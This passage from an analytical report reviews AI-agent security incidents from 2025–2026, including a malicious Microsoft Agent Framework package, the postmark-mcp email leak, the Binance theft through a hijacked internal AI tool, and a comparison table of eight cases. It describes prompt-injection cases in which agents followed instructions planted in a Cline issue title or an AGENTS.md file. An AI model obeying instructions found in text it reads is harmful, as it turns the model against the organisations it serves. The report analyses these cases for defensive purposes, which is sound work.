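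On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the malware also requested new access tokens. The security company SafeDep, quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), warned that replacing stored passwords would not cover these tokens. Microsoft therefore recommends rebuilding affected environments as well as replacing credentials.

The number of victims was probably small. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, which averages roughly 220 every 55 minutes. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service, which captured at most 50 requests. But each request could contain working keys to a company's cloud systems, so the damage may depend more on who the victims were than on how many.

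Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got permission to publish. According to Read, the project's repository contained no release numbered 1.26.1, and the malicious version lacked the source archive that normally comes with each release. This suggests the attacker uploaded the package directly. If so, an installer that required a valid build attestation would have rejected it. The same requirement did not stop the TanStack attack, in which the malicious code ran inside the approved build.

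The *postmark-mcp* package shows how an ordinary line of code can turn an agent's correct action into a leak. Postmark sends email for other companies' software. A developer with no connection to Postmark published the package, an MCP server that let agents send email through the service. The first 15 versions worked as described. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an address the developer controlled.

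The agent chose the right tool and filled in the right recipients. The tool's code added the extra recipient after receiving the call, so a policy check on the call would have found nothing wrong. A check at the email service could have caught it, for example by rejecting any hidden recipient not in the agent's request. Pinning the server to a reviewed earlier version would also have prevented it.

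Koi, which discovered the leak, estimated that it affected about 300 organisations. Koi assumed that a fifth of the package's roughly 1,500 weekly downloads represented active users, so the real number could be quite different. The developer deleted the package from the registry after the discovery, but this did not remove it from machines that already had it.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

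In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal argued in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) that the only new element in the hack was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker. The other steps did not require AI.

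This argument shifts attention from what attackers can do with AI to what companies have connected to it. An internal tool usually has access that an outsider lacks, so taking it over can save an attacker several steps. But "hijacked" could mean that the attackers steered the tool by feeding it text that misled its model, or that they used stolen access to give it normal commands, which would be closer to stealing an employee's account. In either case, it would help to narrow the tool's permissions and to make large transfers require a separate approval that the tool could not give.

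### Steered agents and ordinary malware

The table summarises the eight cases. "Malware plus agent" means that malicious code gave an agent its orders.

| Incident | Kind | Compromised source | Known harm | What stopped it | Earlier control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Malware plus agent | Editor extension | None reported | The attacker's coding error | Narrower token, release review |
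| Nx, August 2025 | Malware plus agent | JavaScript packages | Over 1,000 GitHub tokens leaked | Removal after about five hours | Blocking installation scripts |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Ordinary malware | MCP server | Private emails copied to the developer | Koi's discovery | Pinning to a reviewed version |
| Cline, February 2026 | Steered agent | Issue title, then an official release | About 4,000 downloads of a tampered release | Replacement after eight hours | No command access for the sorting agent |
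| Cursor, October 2026 | Ordinary malware | Marketplace copy of an extension | Up to 5,000 users may have received malware | Removal after 11 hours | Removing secrets from traces, checking cached files |
| AGENTS.md, October 2026 | Steered agent | Instruction file | None known | Security software blocked the package | Approval of new instruction files |
| Binance, October 2026 | Unclear | The company's own AI tool | About $6.3 billion stolen | Nothing stopped the theft | Narrower permissions, separate approval of transfers |
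| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | Ordinary malware | Python package | Up to 50 sets of stolen data | Removal within an hour | Build attestation, delayed updates |

Leaving out Binance, two incidents involved steered agents and five involved malware in agent software. Counting Amazon Q and Nx as steered agents would change those totals to four and three. The stricter count seems better because the attackers in those two cases already had their own code in the victim's software and then used an agent. They didn't need a planted document or message to steer the agent first.

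Some of these attacks did not need an AI agent. The malicious Microsoft packages would have stolen the same passwords if an ordinary program had replaced the agent, and the Postmark server would have leaked email from any program that used it. The attackers who compromised Amazon Q could have written code to delete files directly, and those who compromised Nx could have written code to find them. The AGENTS.md and Cline attacks worked only because the agent followed instructions in the text it read. An ordinary program would only have displayed the AGENTS.md file, and one that sorted Cline's issues by keyword would not have followed an instruction in a title to install a package.

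Most of these attackers used stolen tokens, malicious updates and poorly protected workflows, which were familiar before agents existed. The incidents therefore suggest that agents have not mainly brought a new kind of attack. A company that installs agent software should worry about these older methods first, and the usual software controls work against them.

Still, agents gave the attackers in these incidents several things that ordinary software would not have. In Cline's case, a sentence in a public form was enough to start an attack that ended in a tampered release. An intruder got credentials from Cursor's traces because an agent had seen them while working. The Nx attackers found a capable search tool already installed on their victims' machines, with an option to switch off its safeguards. These incidents support the more modest claim that agents add new ways into a system and new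 things to steal once an attacker is inside.

A company that waited one day before installing any new release would also have avoided the malicious Microsoft, Nx and Cline packages, because each was available for less than a day. For Cursor, the outcome would depend on how the company measured a release's age, because the attacker placed the tampered copies under version numbers that looked like normal releases. The Postmark server and the Amazon extension stayed up for several days, so a one-day wait would have been too short. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so these need an exception. The delay helps only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, although automated scanners can find it without any victim installing it.

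### Attacks that nobody discovers or reports

These cases are a selection, so the two-to-five split does not show how common each kind of attack is. Adding the fake Solidity extension and LiteLLM would make it two to seven. The attack on Clerk's users is harder to classify. Agents could follow a vendor's honest instructions to a malicious package, and it is unclear whether an agent counts as steered when nobody has altered the text it reads.

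Ordinary malware is also easier to find. A malicious package is a file that anyone can download and analyse, and The Hacker News credits eight security companies with reports on the Microsoft attack within a day. An agent misled by a document may leave no unusual file, and the only evidence may be in a private log that nobody reads. Known incidents therefore probably underrepresent steered agents. But security vendors have a reason to publicise any attack that looks new, as with the AGENTS.md file, which harmed nobody.

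Companies also write many of the accounts themselves. Forever Security sells the product that blocked the AGENTS.md attack. Cursor begins its account with "It started at Fireworks", but accepts responsibility for the data it shared, the credentials it issued and the systems it runs. Early accounts can be incomplete even when a company is open about what happened. For example, Cursor's first notice named one malicious version of the extension, and the later update named two.

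None of the eight attacks is known to have relied, as the invoice theft did, on a false fact in a trusted record. That is weak evidence that such thefts don't happen. A company whose agent paid a thief would find a payment to the wrong account and a changed supplier record, just as it would if a clerk had paid. It would probably report an ordinary payment fraud, if it reported anything, and no list of AI incidents would include the theft.
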